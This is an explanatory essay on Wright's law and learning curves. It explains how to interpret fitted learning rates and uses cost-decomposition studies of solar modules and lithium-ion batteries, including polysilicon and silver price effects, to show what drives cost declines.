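# Learning curves and Wright's law in semiconductor and robot manufacturing

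## How learning curves work and what they measure

A learning curve relates a product's unit cost to the number of units already made. In many industries, unit cost falls by about the same percentage each time cumulative production (all units made to date) doubles. That percentage is the learning rate, and the claim that it stays constant is Wright's law, named after the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Paul Wright. Aircraft makers used learning curves to estimate the labour an order would need. Energy modellers now use them to project the price of solar panels and batteries, and some people who expect advanced AI to set off a burst of factory building use them to guess how cheap robots could become.

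Fitting a curve of this kind is easy. Saying why the cost fell is much harder, and a good deal depends on the answer.

### Wright's aircraft and the formula

Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation. According to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, he began in 1922 to study how the cost of aeroplanes varied with quantity, and published the result in 1936. He plotted cost against N, an aeroplane's place in the production sequence. The points dropped steeply and then flattened out on ordinary axes, but lay along a straight line on logarithmic axes.

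The evidence was thin. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that N was below 150 in one of Wright's cases and below 40 in the other. Wright put the number of aeroplanes built on the horizontal axis because they took so long to build, and sold in such small numbers, that monthly output would have been useless. The straight line had no theoretical basis, but it was convenient to compute with and continued to fit the data.

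A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law:

c(x) = c₁ · x^(−w)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is cumulative production and w is the experience exponent. Doubling any x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the learning rate equals 1 − 2^(−w), and w = −log₂(1 − learning rate). A learning rate of 20% therefore corresponds to w ≈ 0.32. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) gives an example from aeroplane production in which the eighth plane takes 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. Practitioners call this an 80% curve because they quote the share of the cost that remains after each doubling, while others quote the reduction. An 80% curve therefore has a 20% learning rate, which often confuses readers who compare sources.

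If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, ten doublings reduce it to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original. Ten doublings also require 1,024 times the cumulative production, which is why young products get cheaper much faster than old ones. A factory with constant yearly output takes one more year to double its first year's total, then two years to double it again, then four, then eight. Output therefore has to keep growing for cost to fall by a steady percentage each year.

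Small differences in the learning rate compound. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives a rate of 20% for solar panels, an average over published studies, but the article's own price series implies a higher one. Cumulative capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts in 1976 to 578,553 in 2019, which is 20.9 doublings, while the price fell from $106.09 to about $0.38 per watt. Each doubling thus divided the price by about 1.31, a fall of 23.7%. (A footnote in the article arrives at 19.3% by treating the 0.31 as the exponent.) At a rate of 20%, the same doublings would have left the price at about $1.00 per watt, more than two and a half times as high.

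"Cost" in a learning curve can also mean either the average cost of all units built so far or the cost of an individual unit. Wright used the cumulative average, measuring the mean labour for all aeroplanes built to date. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, from the US Government Accountability Office's cost guide, gives the example of a 90% curve on which the first 10 units cost $100 on average, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. J. R. Crawford, working from Second World War aircraft data, applied the constant percentage to the individual unit instead, and the formula above is usually read this way. After many units the two versions have the same slope but different levels. If the average follows the power law, the newest unit costs about (1 − w) times the average, or 68% of it at a learning rate of 20%. Mistaking the average for the cost of the next unit would then overstate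 that cost by nearly half.

### What a fitted curve lumps together

If a factory's unit cost halves while its cumulative production doubles three times, its learning rate is about 21%, no matter which of several quite different causes lowered the cost.

Costs may fall because workers become quicker with practice. Psychologists have long known a "power law of practice" for tasks such as rolling cigars or reading inverted text, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) note in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that the direction of causation is clear at this level under experimental conditions. Costs may also fall because engineers redesign the product or the production process after hearing from the shop floor what keeps going wrong. Both are learning by doing in the strict sense, which is the part of a cost decline that production experience itself causes.

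Economies of scale are distinct from learning. A plant that makes more per month can spread the cost of setting up its machines over more units and divide the work more finely. That saving depends on the current rate of output, so the plant would lose it if orders fell, whereas a trained workforce keeps at least some of its skill. Research is also distinct from learning, since a laboratory can find a cheaper process before anyone has produced much. Inputs may also have become cheaper for reasons entirely outside the factory.

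Wright knew that his curve reflected several causes. Mishina quotes his list, which begins with "the improvement in proficiency of a workman" and goes on to fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling and standardisation that let less skilled people do the job. Mishina finds this list almost identical to the one Adam Smith used to explain the advantages of scale in a pin factory, where ten men made 48,000 pins a day. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts three explanations in Wright's paper and accepts only one as unambiguously organisational learning. He adds that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

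Cumulative production is the sum of yearly output, so in a growing industry both rise while cost falls, and a regression can hardly separate their effects, even with more data of the usual kind. The effects of research are also hard to separate from those of experience. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, cite an argument by Sinclair and others that firms that have produced a lot expect to keep producing a lot, and therefore find research worth paying for. In that case, cumulative production would predict the cost decline well even though research caused it.

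The mixture also affects the shape of the curve. Colasuonno reports a 1952 study by W. Z. Hirsch, who gathered data by department and found that machining followed an 87.1% curve on average and assembly a 75.4% curve, or learning rates of roughly 13% and 25%. A sum of power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law, so a product made of such parts cannot keep a constant learning rate. The mathematician Goff explains in a newsletter on energy subsidies that the parts whose costs fall quickly shrink as a share of the total until the slower ones dominate. Suppose half of a machine's cost is in parts that get 25% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative output, and half is in parts that get 10% cheaper. Its overall learning rate is 17.5% at first. After ten doublings, the slower parts make up 86% of the remaining cost, and the next doubling reduces the total by only about 12%. If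 some part of the cost, such as raw metal, does not fall with experience, it forms a cost floor, and the overall learning rate falls towards zero.

A high learning rate isn't evidence of a well-run factory either, because a firm that starts out disorganized can have one too. Colasuonno describes a Boeing study that concluded that thorough planning and tooling before production make the first unit cheaper and the curve flatter, since less is left to improve.

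Wright's curve concerned one model of aircraft in one plant, and he assumed that no major design changes would interrupt production. The Boston Consulting Group made a much broader claim in 1966. In *The Experience Curve*, Henderson distinguishes the learning curve, which he says covers direct labour and falls by some 10 to 15% per doubling, from the experience curve, which covers all costs. The distinction is useful in a slightly wider form, where a learning curve describes one product, plant or firm and an experience curve describes a whole industry, with every cause of cost decline included. Henderson thought the effect universal and "beyond question", but granted that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism. A planner can extrapolate a cost trend without understanding the mechanism, but needs to understand it to predict what happens when production suddenly triples.

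### Wright's law and the passage of time

Costs may fall over time regardless of how much is produced. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and economists have generalised his observation into a rival to Wright's law. Under this generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage per year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares the two laws with a third, due to Goddard, in which cost depends only on annual output, as it would if economies of scale fully explained changes in cost.

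These are plainly different claims about the world. In ordinary times they are nearly impossible to tell apart, for a reason that Sahal pointed out in 1979. Let cost fall at a steady rate m and let cumulative production grow at a steady rate g, both continuously compounded:

c = c₀ · e^(−mt) and x = x₀ · e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for time gives t = ln(x/x₀)/g. Putting that into the first gives

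c = c₀ · (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law, with w = m/g. The derivation does not assume that production lowers cost, so two steady trends can produce a perfect experience curve even if they are unrelated.

The identity holds closely in real data. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues found that over 41 years, solar panel prices fell at a rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, which matches the exponent they fitted directly. Production often grows steadily, and cumulative production grows even more steadily because adding up the years smooths out the fluctuations.

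The exponent is the ratio of the rate of improvement to the growth rate of cumulative production, so it can be large even when improvement is slow. In the same data, the fitted exponent for milk, where the researchers use a measure of performance in place of cost, is 2.6, which converts to a learning rate of 83%. Milk's performance improved by only about 2% a year, but its cumulative production grew by less than 1% a year.

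If output has long grown by 30% a year, so has cumulative production. At a learning rate of 20%, Wright's law then multiplies cost by 1.3^(−0.32), or about 0.92, each year, which is a decline of 8%. The generalised Moore's law, fitted to the same history, also forecasts a decline of 8% a year. The choice of law begins to matter only when growth departs from 30%. Because the two laws agree when growth is steady, tests on past data have found only a small advantage for Wright's.

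If cumulative production then starts to double every year, cost falls by 20% a year under Wright's law, leaving 11% of the original cost after ten years. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost still falls by 8% a year, leaving 43%. If the surge then ends and yearly output shrinks, cost rises again under Goddard's law. It keeps falling under Wright's law, but more slowly because each doubling takes longer, and it continues to fall by 8% a year under Moore's law.

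### When lower cost is the cause

Falling costs can also raise production, because cheaper goods sell better. Economists call this reverse causality, and it can produce a plausible learning rate even when making more of a product does nothing to lower its cost.

A product's cost might fall by 5% a year because a supplier in another industry keeps improving a component. Suppose the firm passes the saving on to its customers. At a constant price, demand would grow by 5% a year, and each 1% price cut adds another 2% to sales, so output grows by about 5 + 2 × 5 = 15% a year. Sahal's identity then gives an exponent of 5/15, or one third, and a learning rate of about 21%, even though nobody in the factory has learned anything. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a simulation by Thompson in which cost depends only on time and random shocks, and demand responds to price. A regression on the simulated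 data still finds an effect of experience.

Both experience and outside causes probably lower costs. If outside causes lower cost at a yearly rate m, and experience lowers it further with a true exponent w, then the total yearly decline is m + w·g, where g is the yearly growth rate of cumulative output. Dividing that total by g gives the fitted exponent, w + m/g. The fitted exponent therefore overstates learning by m/g, and the overstatement is larger when output grows more slowly.

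This matters for public policy because governments justify subsidies for young industries by arguing that extra production will push a technology "down its learning curve". It also affects the ten-year comparison above. Suppose that half of the 8% annual decline came from experience and half from other causes, which is about the split that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found for American weapons production in the Second World War. The true learning rate is then a little under 11%, rather than the 20% implied by the fitted curve. If cumulative production now doubles every year, cost falls by about 14% a year and after ten years is 21% of its starting level. The surge in production still lowers cost a great deal, but the final cost is twice what the fitted curve predicted.

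### Prices in place of costs

Manufacturers rarely publish their unit costs, so most experience curves use sale prices. The difference between price and unit cost is the gross margin, which changes over time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, whose data are largely prices, warn that using prices introduces a bias whenever price and cost change at different rates, as they will if a firm sets its prices with future cost reductions in mind.

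Using prices instead of costs can greatly bias an estimated learning rate. Suppose a firm sells a component for $100 that costs $90 to make, and the cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. After three doublings the cost is $46, but the firm has no competitor and keeps the price at $100. An analyst with price data would estimate a learning rate of zero. Then a rival enters the market, and during the fourth doubling the price falls to $41, just above the cost of $37. The analyst would now estimate a learning rate of 59%, although the cost still fell by only 20%.

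The Boston Consulting Group built its theory on semiconductor prices, in which Henderson describes two patterns. Some prices declined steadily, by about 25% per doubling, while others stayed flat for long periods and then fell steeply for a long time. He took the first pattern to be the experience curve itself. The second is what one would expect if sellers kept their margins until competition forced prices down, though prices alone cannot prove this. When a glut forces manufacturers to sell at a loss, the price curve also looks steeper than the actual fall in production costs.

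### Why the cause matters for rapid growth

In the debate about advanced AI, a takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities, and then the economy, grow much faster than before. An industrial explosion is the physical side of a takeoff, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate.

A demand surge, meaning a sudden rise in orders that lower prices did not cause, would push cumulative production far off its old trend. A fitted learning rate would then no longer be a safe guide, because production experience, factory scale, outside research and input prices would stop changing together as they had before. If the past decline in robot costs came from practice on the line and redesign, robots would get cheaper about as fast as factories could build them, and cheaper robots would make the next round of building easier. If the decline came from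 scale, costs would fall quickly but might stop falling once the plants were large enough. If it came from research in other fields, making more robots would do little to lower their cost, and the question would be whether AI could speed up that research. If it came from cheap inputs, a surge could well raise costs for a while, since every new factory would be bidding for the same motors, copper and chips.

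## Solar panels: a steady price decline and its interruptions

Solar panels are the best-known case of Wright's law. The price of a panel, or module, fell by more than 99% between 1976 and 2019. By the end of 2025 it had fallen to about $0.09 per watt of rated output, according to ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's annual technology roadmap. Manufacturers had by then shipped 3,178 gigawatts in all, about 23 doublings of the 1976 total.

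On logarithmic axes, most yearly module prices since 1976 lie near a straight line. The clearest exceptions are the mid-2000s, when modules stopped getting cheaper, and 2023 and 2024, when the price dropped much faster than the trend.

### How the learning rate depends on the years

ITRPV fits a learning rate of 26.0% to prices from 1976 to 2025. Earlier editions gave lower figures. pv magazine's *SEMI roadmap predicts average module power of 310Wp by 2025* (2015) reported about 21%, and pv magazine's *Solar costs set to continue falling according to ITRPV roadmap* (2020) reported 23.5% with data to 2019. The estimate has risen by about five percentage points in about a decade, whereas a constant learning rate would have produced only small movements up and down. Recent prices must therefore lie well below the line through the older ones.

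The starting year matters even more. The fitted rate from 2006 to 2025 is 40.8%. After three more doublings, cumulative shipments would reach about 25,000 gigawatts, and the price would be 3.6 cents per watt on the 26.0% line and 1.9 cents on the 40.8% line.

A silicon shortage was keeping prices high in 2006 and a glut was keeping them low in 2025, so measuring between those years exaggerates the learning rate. This probably explains only part of the steeper slope, though. If the true learning rate were 35%, with the first price 50% above the trend and the last 20% below it, a line between the two end points over nine doublings would show a rate of about 39%. Most of the gap between 26% and 40.8% therefore needs another explanation. The obvious candidate is mass production in China, which ITRPV also dates from 2006.

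### What made modules cheaper

To make a module, manufacturers melt purified silicon, known as polysilicon, into ingots and saw these into thin wafers. They turn each wafer into a cell and wire the cells together under glass. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, wrote the cost of making a module as an equation to estimate how much each term contributed to the decline. They used manufacturing costs rather than prices. In 2015 dollars, the cost of a typical module fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

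Their cost per watt, C, has this form:

C = k · [A·v·ρ·p + A·c + q·(K/K₀)^(−b)] / (A·η·y)

The three terms in square brackets are the costs per wafer of silicon, other materials and running the plant. A is the wafer's area, v the thickness of silicon used, including waste, ρ the density of silicon and p the price of polysilicon. The other materials cost c per unit of area. Plant costs (labour, electricity, maintenance and depreciation) are q at a reference plant size K₀ and fall as the plant size K grows. In the denominator, η is the module's efficiency, the share of sunlight it converts to electricity, and y is the yield, the share of wafers, cells and modules that are usable. The constant k accounts for the strength of sunlight and the layout of the module.

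Every cost per watt is inversely proportional to efficiency and yield, so a 10% gain in efficiency lowers the cost per watt of silicon, glass and labour by about 9%. A larger wafer doesn't lower material costs per watt, because it needs proportionally more material, but it spreads the plant's costs over more watts. Running costs per module fall as plants get larger, with a scaling exponent b of 0.27, so doubling a plant's size lowers them by 17%.

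Dividing up the credit takes some care, because the variables multiply one another. If efficiency doubles while the price of silicon halves, silicon costs a quarter as much per watt, and there is no obvious way to split the saving. Kavlak and colleagues treat the change as a series of tiny steps. The contribution of each variable is then

C̃ · ln(factor after / factor before), where C̃ = (C₂ − C₁) / (ln C₂ − ln C₁)

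and C₁ and C₂ are the costs it acts on at the start and end of the period. Efficiency, for example, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001 and acted on all three kinds of cost, whose averages in this sense add up to $12.3 per watt. Multiplying by ln(13/8), or 0.49, gives about $6, which is 24% of the $25 decline.

The shares for all the variables, as Kavlak and colleagues calculated them, are:

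| Source of the cost decline | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Price of polysilicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Silicon used per unit of wafer area | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Wafer area | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Plant size | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

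The last column mostly describes the years before 2001, when $25 of the $28 fall in cost per watt occurred. Learning rates measure percentage declines, which give the later years much more weight. Cost fell by 86% up to 2001 and by a further 74% from then to 2012. Weighting each period by its percentage decline raises the share attributed to plant size from 11% to about a fifth.

Each of these changes came from different work. Company, university and government laboratories raised efficiency with textured surfaces, anti-reflective coatings and treatments that prevent charge loss at the cell's surface. Better wire saws helped reduce wafer thickness from 500 to 180 micrometres. Engineers learned to grow larger crystals and cast larger ingots, and wafer area rose from 90 to 243 square centimetres. Automation reduced handling and breakage, which helped raise yield from 75% to 95%. The typical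 plant's yearly output grew from 1 megawatt in 1980 to 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012.

Kavlak and colleagues then sorted the changes by broader cause. They counted a change as research if it required a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came in small steps from routine production. They counted savings from larger plants and bulk purchases as economies of scale. By this classification, research accounted for 59% of the decline from 1980 to 2012, scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%. In the later period alone, scale accounted for about 47% and research for about 43%.

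The figure for learning by doing includes only the contribution of yield, and it depends heavily on how the causes of lower cost are sorted. Kavlak and colleagues acknowledge that routine work on the production line may also have helped to save silicon and enlarge wafers. If both improvements were attributed entirely to learning by doing, its share would be 32%. Yield can contribute little more in any case, because raising it from 95% to 100% would lower cost by only 5%.

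*Beyond the learning curve* (Nemet, 2006), an earlier decomposition of this kind, also found that learning by doing had a limited effect. Nemet attributes 46% of the decline between 1980 and 2001 to plant size, while Kavlak and colleagues attribute only 8% to it. Nemet assumed that every cost falls as plants grow. Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for plant costs, reasoning that material costs depend mainly on area. They also measured plant size in modules per year instead of watts. The typical plant's output grew 13-fold in watts over those years but less than fivefold in modules, because each module became more powerful. Treating that added power as plant growth would count some of the same gain twice, so the lower estimate seems sounder.

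Learning by doing accounts for only a small share of the decline in costs, but demand also lowered costs in other ways. Growing sales paid for larger plants and gave companies a reason to do research. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar power, account for about 60% of the decline if half of the research gains came from private firms, and roughly a third if private research had no effect. They also estimate that up to 23% of the decline came from developments outside the solar industry, including advances in chipmaking. Making more solar panels would not have produced these spillovers, which are cost reductions at one firm or site caused by experience gained at another.

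### The polysilicon shortage

Chipmakers need purer silicon than solar manufacturers do, and before 2000 they used more than 80% of the world's polysilicon. Solar firms mostly used wafers that chipmakers had rejected. These were a cheap source of silicon while the solar industry was small, but their supply depended on demand for chips and could not keep up with demand for solar panels.

Around 2006 the solar industry overtook the chip industry as a user of polysilicon. New polysilicon plants take years to build, so the price surged, and modules stopped getting cheaper even though manufacturers were shipping more than ever. Kavlak and colleagues date the shortage to 2005–2008, and ITRPV to 2004–2006.

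An input that makes up a modest part of the cost can still have this effect. In 2001, silicon accounted for $0.56 of a module's cost of $4.08 per watt. If the price of silicon had risen fivefold and nothing else had changed, the module would have cost 55% more. At a learning rate of 26%, cumulative production would have had to double about one and a half times to bring the cost back to its old level.

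High prices eventually led polysilicon producers to expand quickly. By 2012 the solar industry used about 90% of their output, and the price was $26 per kilogram, compared with $36 in 2001. The decomposition above compares only 2001 and 2012, so it leaves out the shortage between those years and shows the price of polysilicon as a small saving. In 2006, however, demand had raised module prices, and the benefit of larger polysilicon plants was still some years away.

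### Prices below cost

The recent departure from the line has the opposite cause, too much capacity. At the end of 2025, factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year, but ITRPV puts shipments for the year at 706 gigawatts. *Trends 2025*, from the International Energy Agency's solar programme (IEA PVPS, 2025), describes extreme overcapacity since 2023 and "unsustainably low prices" that threatened manufacturers in every region.

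Manufacturers can have good reason to sell at a loss. Shutting a factory doesn't recover the money spent on it, so a firm loses less by running it as long as the price exceeds the cash cost, which covers materials, wages and power but not wear on the plant. When many firms do this, the price can stay below the full cost for a long time.

The roadmap's figures give a rough idea of how much this distorted the curve. In 2024 cumulative shipments grew by about 40%, which at a learning rate of 26% should have lowered the price by 14%, but it fell by 33%, according to TaiyangNews' *Solar PV Industry Sets 703 GW Shipment Record in 2024*. In 2025 cumulative shipments grew by another 29%, which should have lowered the price by 10%, but it rose by about 9%. Taken alone, 2024 would imply a learning rate of 56%, and 2025 would imply negative learning, in which cost rises with cumulative production. Production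 methods can hardly have changed that abruptly, so these swings came from changes in the gap between price and cost.

If the price at the end of 2025 was 20% below cost, that would add less than one percentage point to a learning rate measured between the first and last points of the whole series, which are 23 doublings apart. The effect would be several times larger over nine doublings, or over the even shorter histories that analysts often use to estimate learning rates for young products.

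### Silver, glass and prices since 2025

As solar cells improved, materials other than silicon grew from 32% of module cost in 1980 to 51% in 2012. Silver is now the most expensive of them. Manufacturers print it on the cell as a paste to carry the current. In one common Chinese module, silver paste rose from 9.9% of the full cost in January 2025 to 22.1% a year later, according to SMM's *Soaring Silver Prices Propel Solar Cell Tech Revolution* (2026). pv magazine's *Solar module prices lagging behind soaring silver costs* (2026) gives a lower share of 16 to 17%, which is still more than polysilicon's share of about 10%, reported in PV Tech's *What is dictating solar module price increases?* (2026). Glass and aluminium are the largest costs in the final assembly, and their prices are steadier.

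A standard cell now needs about 10 milligrams of silver per watt, so every $1,000 on the price of a kilogram adds one cent per watt. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) reports that silver reached $3,729 per kilogram in January 2026 and was $2,452 in June. At the June price, the silver alone costs about 2.5 cents per watt, more than the 1.9 cents that the 40.8% line predicts for an entire module after three more doublings. Modules could reach the predicted price only if silver became much cheaper or manufacturers used far less of it.

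Solar modules used about a fifth of the world's silver supply in 2025, so a surge in solar production would affect the price of silver. The recent rise also had other causes. Investors were buying silver as a safe asset, and pv magazine USA (2026) reports that AI data centres, electric vehicles and power infrastructure supported demand while the solar industry's use weakened. Reuters' *Global solar industry accelerates shift from silver to copper as costs soar* (2026) quotes a consultant who estimated that panel costs had risen 7 to 15% over twelve months, with silver the largest contributor.

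Manufacturers can redesign panels to use less silver. After an earlier peak in silver prices in 2011, the solar industry's use of silver fell by about 30% in three years even as installations grew, according to pv magazine. Copper is the main substitute, but it can corrode, and panels carry warranties of some 20 years. SMM reports that buyers generally want at least five years of field data before they trust a new design, and expects silver-free cells to reach at most 50 gigawatts in 2026. Silver therefore sets a minimum cost that engineers can lower, but the need for years of outdoor testing limits how fast they can do so, regardless of how many panels factories produce.

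Prices have recovered somewhat from the low of about $0.08 per watt at the end of 2024. ITRPV attributes the rise in 2025 mainly to China's halt on new factory capacity. China has since removed the tax rebates on exported modules, which raises the cost of selling abroad. Polysilicon producers have also tried to buy up and close surplus plants, and in October 2026 they proposed minimum prices. *China solar module prices steady as proposed price floors meet skepticism* (2026) reports doubt in the market about that plan. pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026) puts the export price of a standard Chinese module at $0.106 per watt in mid-November. This benchmark differs from the roadmap's average, but together they suggest that prices rose by perhaps a third in two years while cumulative production continued to grow.

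The increase has not restored normal margins. SMM's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) describes how buyers resisted when manufacturers tried to pass on higher costs in the third quarter of 2026. In October, some sellers were clearing old stock for less than $0.10 per watt. SMM's *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (2026) puts Chinese domestic prices that month at about 0.70 to 0.72 yuan per watt, close to most manufacturers' cash cost. At that price, a typical manufacturer can pay for materials, workers and electricity but has almost nothing left to cover the cost of its factory.

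## Lithium-ion batteries: how much of the decline comes from production experience

Lithium-ion batteries have become cheaper about as fast as solar panels. In 1991, when they first went on sale, the cells cost around $9,200 per kilowatt-hour. By 2024 they cost $78, according to IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades*, which takes its figures from Our World in Data. Since 1998 the price has fallen 19% on average with each doubling of cumulative production.

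Battery prices fell 19% with each doubling of cumulative production, but economists who tried to isolate the effect of a battery maker's own past production on its costs estimated a learning rate of only 9.2%. The two rates can both be correct because the 19% includes everything else that affected prices while production grew. Ten doublings would leave 12% of the original cost at the higher rate and 38% at the lower one.

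### What counts as a cheaper battery

Even the industry-wide learning rate depends on the measure. Most curves use the price per kilowatt-hour. On that basis, *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2021) found a learning rate of 20% for all cells and 24% for cylindrical ones. Price per kilowatt-hour doesn't reflect the improvement when a cell shrinks to half its size but stores the same energy at the same price. When the paper also accounted for energy density, the energy a cell stores in a given volume, the rates rose to 27% and 31%, and the yearly price decline rose from 13% to 17%.

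The better measure depends on how the battery is used. A car or a mobile robot has to carry its battery, so density is worth paying for, whereas a battery beside a power station can be bulky. Ziegler and Trancik suggest that the need to improve density and other qualities may have kept the price per kilowatt-hour from falling faster.

### Working back from the price of a car

Battery makers keep their costs secret. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, therefore estimated them from the prices of electric cars. Their data give yearly sales and prices for each model from 2013 to 2020 in 13 countries, which together bought over 95% of the world's electric cars. The data also identify each model's battery supplier and the subsidy its buyers received. The economists split the retail price into four parts:

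car price = battery cost + cost of the rest of the car + battery maker's markup + carmaker's markup

They began with the carmaker's markup, which depends on how readily buyers go elsewhere. A statistical model of demand, in which some buyers care more about price than others, gives the sales a carmaker would lose by charging more. If the carmaker sets the most profitable price given its rivals' prices, and sells only one model, then

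markup = p / ε

where p is the price and ε is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. The average battery-electric car in the data cost $45,000. If ε were 3, the markup would be $15,000, and if it were 5, $9,000. A firm with several models can charge somewhat more, because some of the buyers it loses on one car choose another of its cars.

The battery maker's markup comes from a model of bargaining. Each carmaker and supplier agree on a price that divides what they gain by dealing with each other:

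battery markup = λ/(1 − λ) × markup under equal bargaining power

Here λ is the supplier's bargaining weight, between 0 and 1. The last term comes from the demand model, which predicts what buyers would do if the two firms failed to agree and the car never reached the market. A supplier with a weight of one third would get half the markup it would get if the two firms had equal weight.

Subtracting both markups leaves the combined cost of the car and its battery. In a simpler calculation in the same paper, Barwick and colleagues separated the two by removing the part of each car's price explained by its size, horsepower, brand, country and year, then dividing the rest by battery capacity. The result fell between 2014 and 2020 almost exactly as battery prices did in the annual survey by the research firm BloombergNEF.

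Reverse causality is a problem here too, since a supplier with low costs wins more orders and so gains more experience. The economists therefore used subsidies to identify differences in experience that were unrelated to a supplier's own efficiency. A supplier whose batteries went into heavily subsidised cars gained experience faster than one whose customers sold cars in countries with smaller subsidies. From January 2016 to June 2019, China also limited its subsidies to cars with batteries from approved suppliers, all of them Chinese. During those years CATL and BYD, the two largest, grew much faster than their Japanese and South Korean rivals, and the adjusted prices of cars with their batteries fell faster.

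Subsidies could also have helped the favoured suppliers build bigger plants or do more research. Barwick and colleagues control for scale, and their result holds when they also control for each firm's innovation, measured by patent counts. But patents miss much of the work done to improve production processes, so their estimate of learning from production may still include some gains from company research.

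### From 7.5% to 9.2%

The learning rate has changed between versions of the paper by Barwick and colleagues. It was 8.6% in a 2024 seminar notice (EPIC, *Hyuk-soo Kwon, University of Chicago*), 7.5% in the January 2025 version, and 9.2% in the latest abstract. All three are less than half the industry-wide rate.

In the January 2025 version, suppliers' experience accounts for 35.5% of the fall in battery costs from 2013 to 2020, and technical progress across the industry for 39.9%. The remaining quarter comes from carmakers' experience in assembly, changes in battery chemistry, input prices and economies of scale. At a learning rate of 9.2%, the share due to suppliers' experience would be about 44%.

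Battery makers have a lot to learn from production because they must tune hundreds of settings that affect one another, and tiny impurities can ruin a cell. Barwick and colleagues cite the Nevada factory of Tesla and Panasonic, which at first scrapped 80 to 90% of its output and took years to bring that down to 15%. At a scrap rate of 80%, a factory makes five cells for each one it can sell. At 15%, it makes about 1.2. If every cell costs the same to make, this improvement lowers the cost per good cell by 76%. Eliminating the remaining scrap would lower that reduced cost by only 15%.

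An expansion of the whole industry would probably lower costs by more than 9.2% per doubling. If one supplier learns a better method from production and its rivals soon copy it, the model counts most of the benefit as industry-wide progress. The estimate also leaves out economies of scale, which a large expansion would bring. But some of the industry-wide progress came from laboratories and would have happened anyway, so 19% is probably too high.

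Even the lower rate can have a large effect on demand, because cheaper batteries increase sales of electric cars, which adds to production experience. In simulations by Barwick and colleagues, subsidies without learning raised cumulative sales of electric cars by 29.9%. Subsidies and learning together raised them by 170%, which is 60% more than the sum of their separate effects. Battery makers kept little of the benefit; CATL captured only 22% of the gains from its own additional learning, and the rest went to others, including carmakers and drivers. Battery makers therefore have too little reason to expand production to gain experience, which is an argument for subsidies.

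### Research and scale

The engineering study *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) gives production experience a smaller role. It examined the 97% fall in price since lithium-ion batteries first went on sale, and attributes more than half of the cost reduction to public and private research, mostly in chemistry and materials science. MIT News reports that economies of scale came second, which means learning by doing contributed less than either research or scale. Lower prices for cathode materials, which go into the battery's positive electrode, accounted for 18% of the reduction, and lower non-material costs for 14%. These two figures overlap with the contributions of research and scale, since either may have caused these changes.

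The studies cover different years and define learning differently. If an engineer finds out why cells keep failing on the line and a laboratory then develops a better electrode coating, an engineering study would probably class the coating as research. The statistical method of Barwick and colleagues would attribute it to experience if suppliers with more past production made such improvements sooner. Both studies still attribute more than half of the decline to something other than learning by doing.

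### A floor under the cost

Practice in a battery factory does not make nickel or lithium cheaper to buy. Adding a cost floor to Wright's law gives

c(x) = m + a · x^(−w)

where m is the part of unit cost that never falls and a is the rest of the first unit's cost. The apparent learning rate is the falling part's own learning rate multiplied by its share of current cost.

Suppose materials make up 60% of the cost and never get cheaper, while the other 40% falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Ten doublings reduce that 40% to 4.3% of the original cost, so about 64% of the original total remains, compared with 11% if the whole cost fell at 20% per doubling. The apparent learning rate drops from 8% for the first doubling to 1.3% for the eleventh.

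Lithium-ion cells now cost less than 1% of their 1991 price, so any part of the cost that has never fallen must have been less than 1% of the price in 1991. That part could still make up most of the cost today, because all the other costs have fallen.

Prices in 2022 seemed to support this. The average price of a battery pack, which consists of many cells wired together, rose 7% that year to $151 per kilowatt-hour, after years of annual declines of nearly 10%. Energy-Storage.News' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time* reports that this was the first increase since BloombergNEF began its survey in 2010, and lists more expensive materials and components, pandemic shipping problems and inflation among the causes. If materials made up 60% of the cost and other costs continued to fall by 10%, an 18% rise in material prices alone would have been enough to cause the increase.

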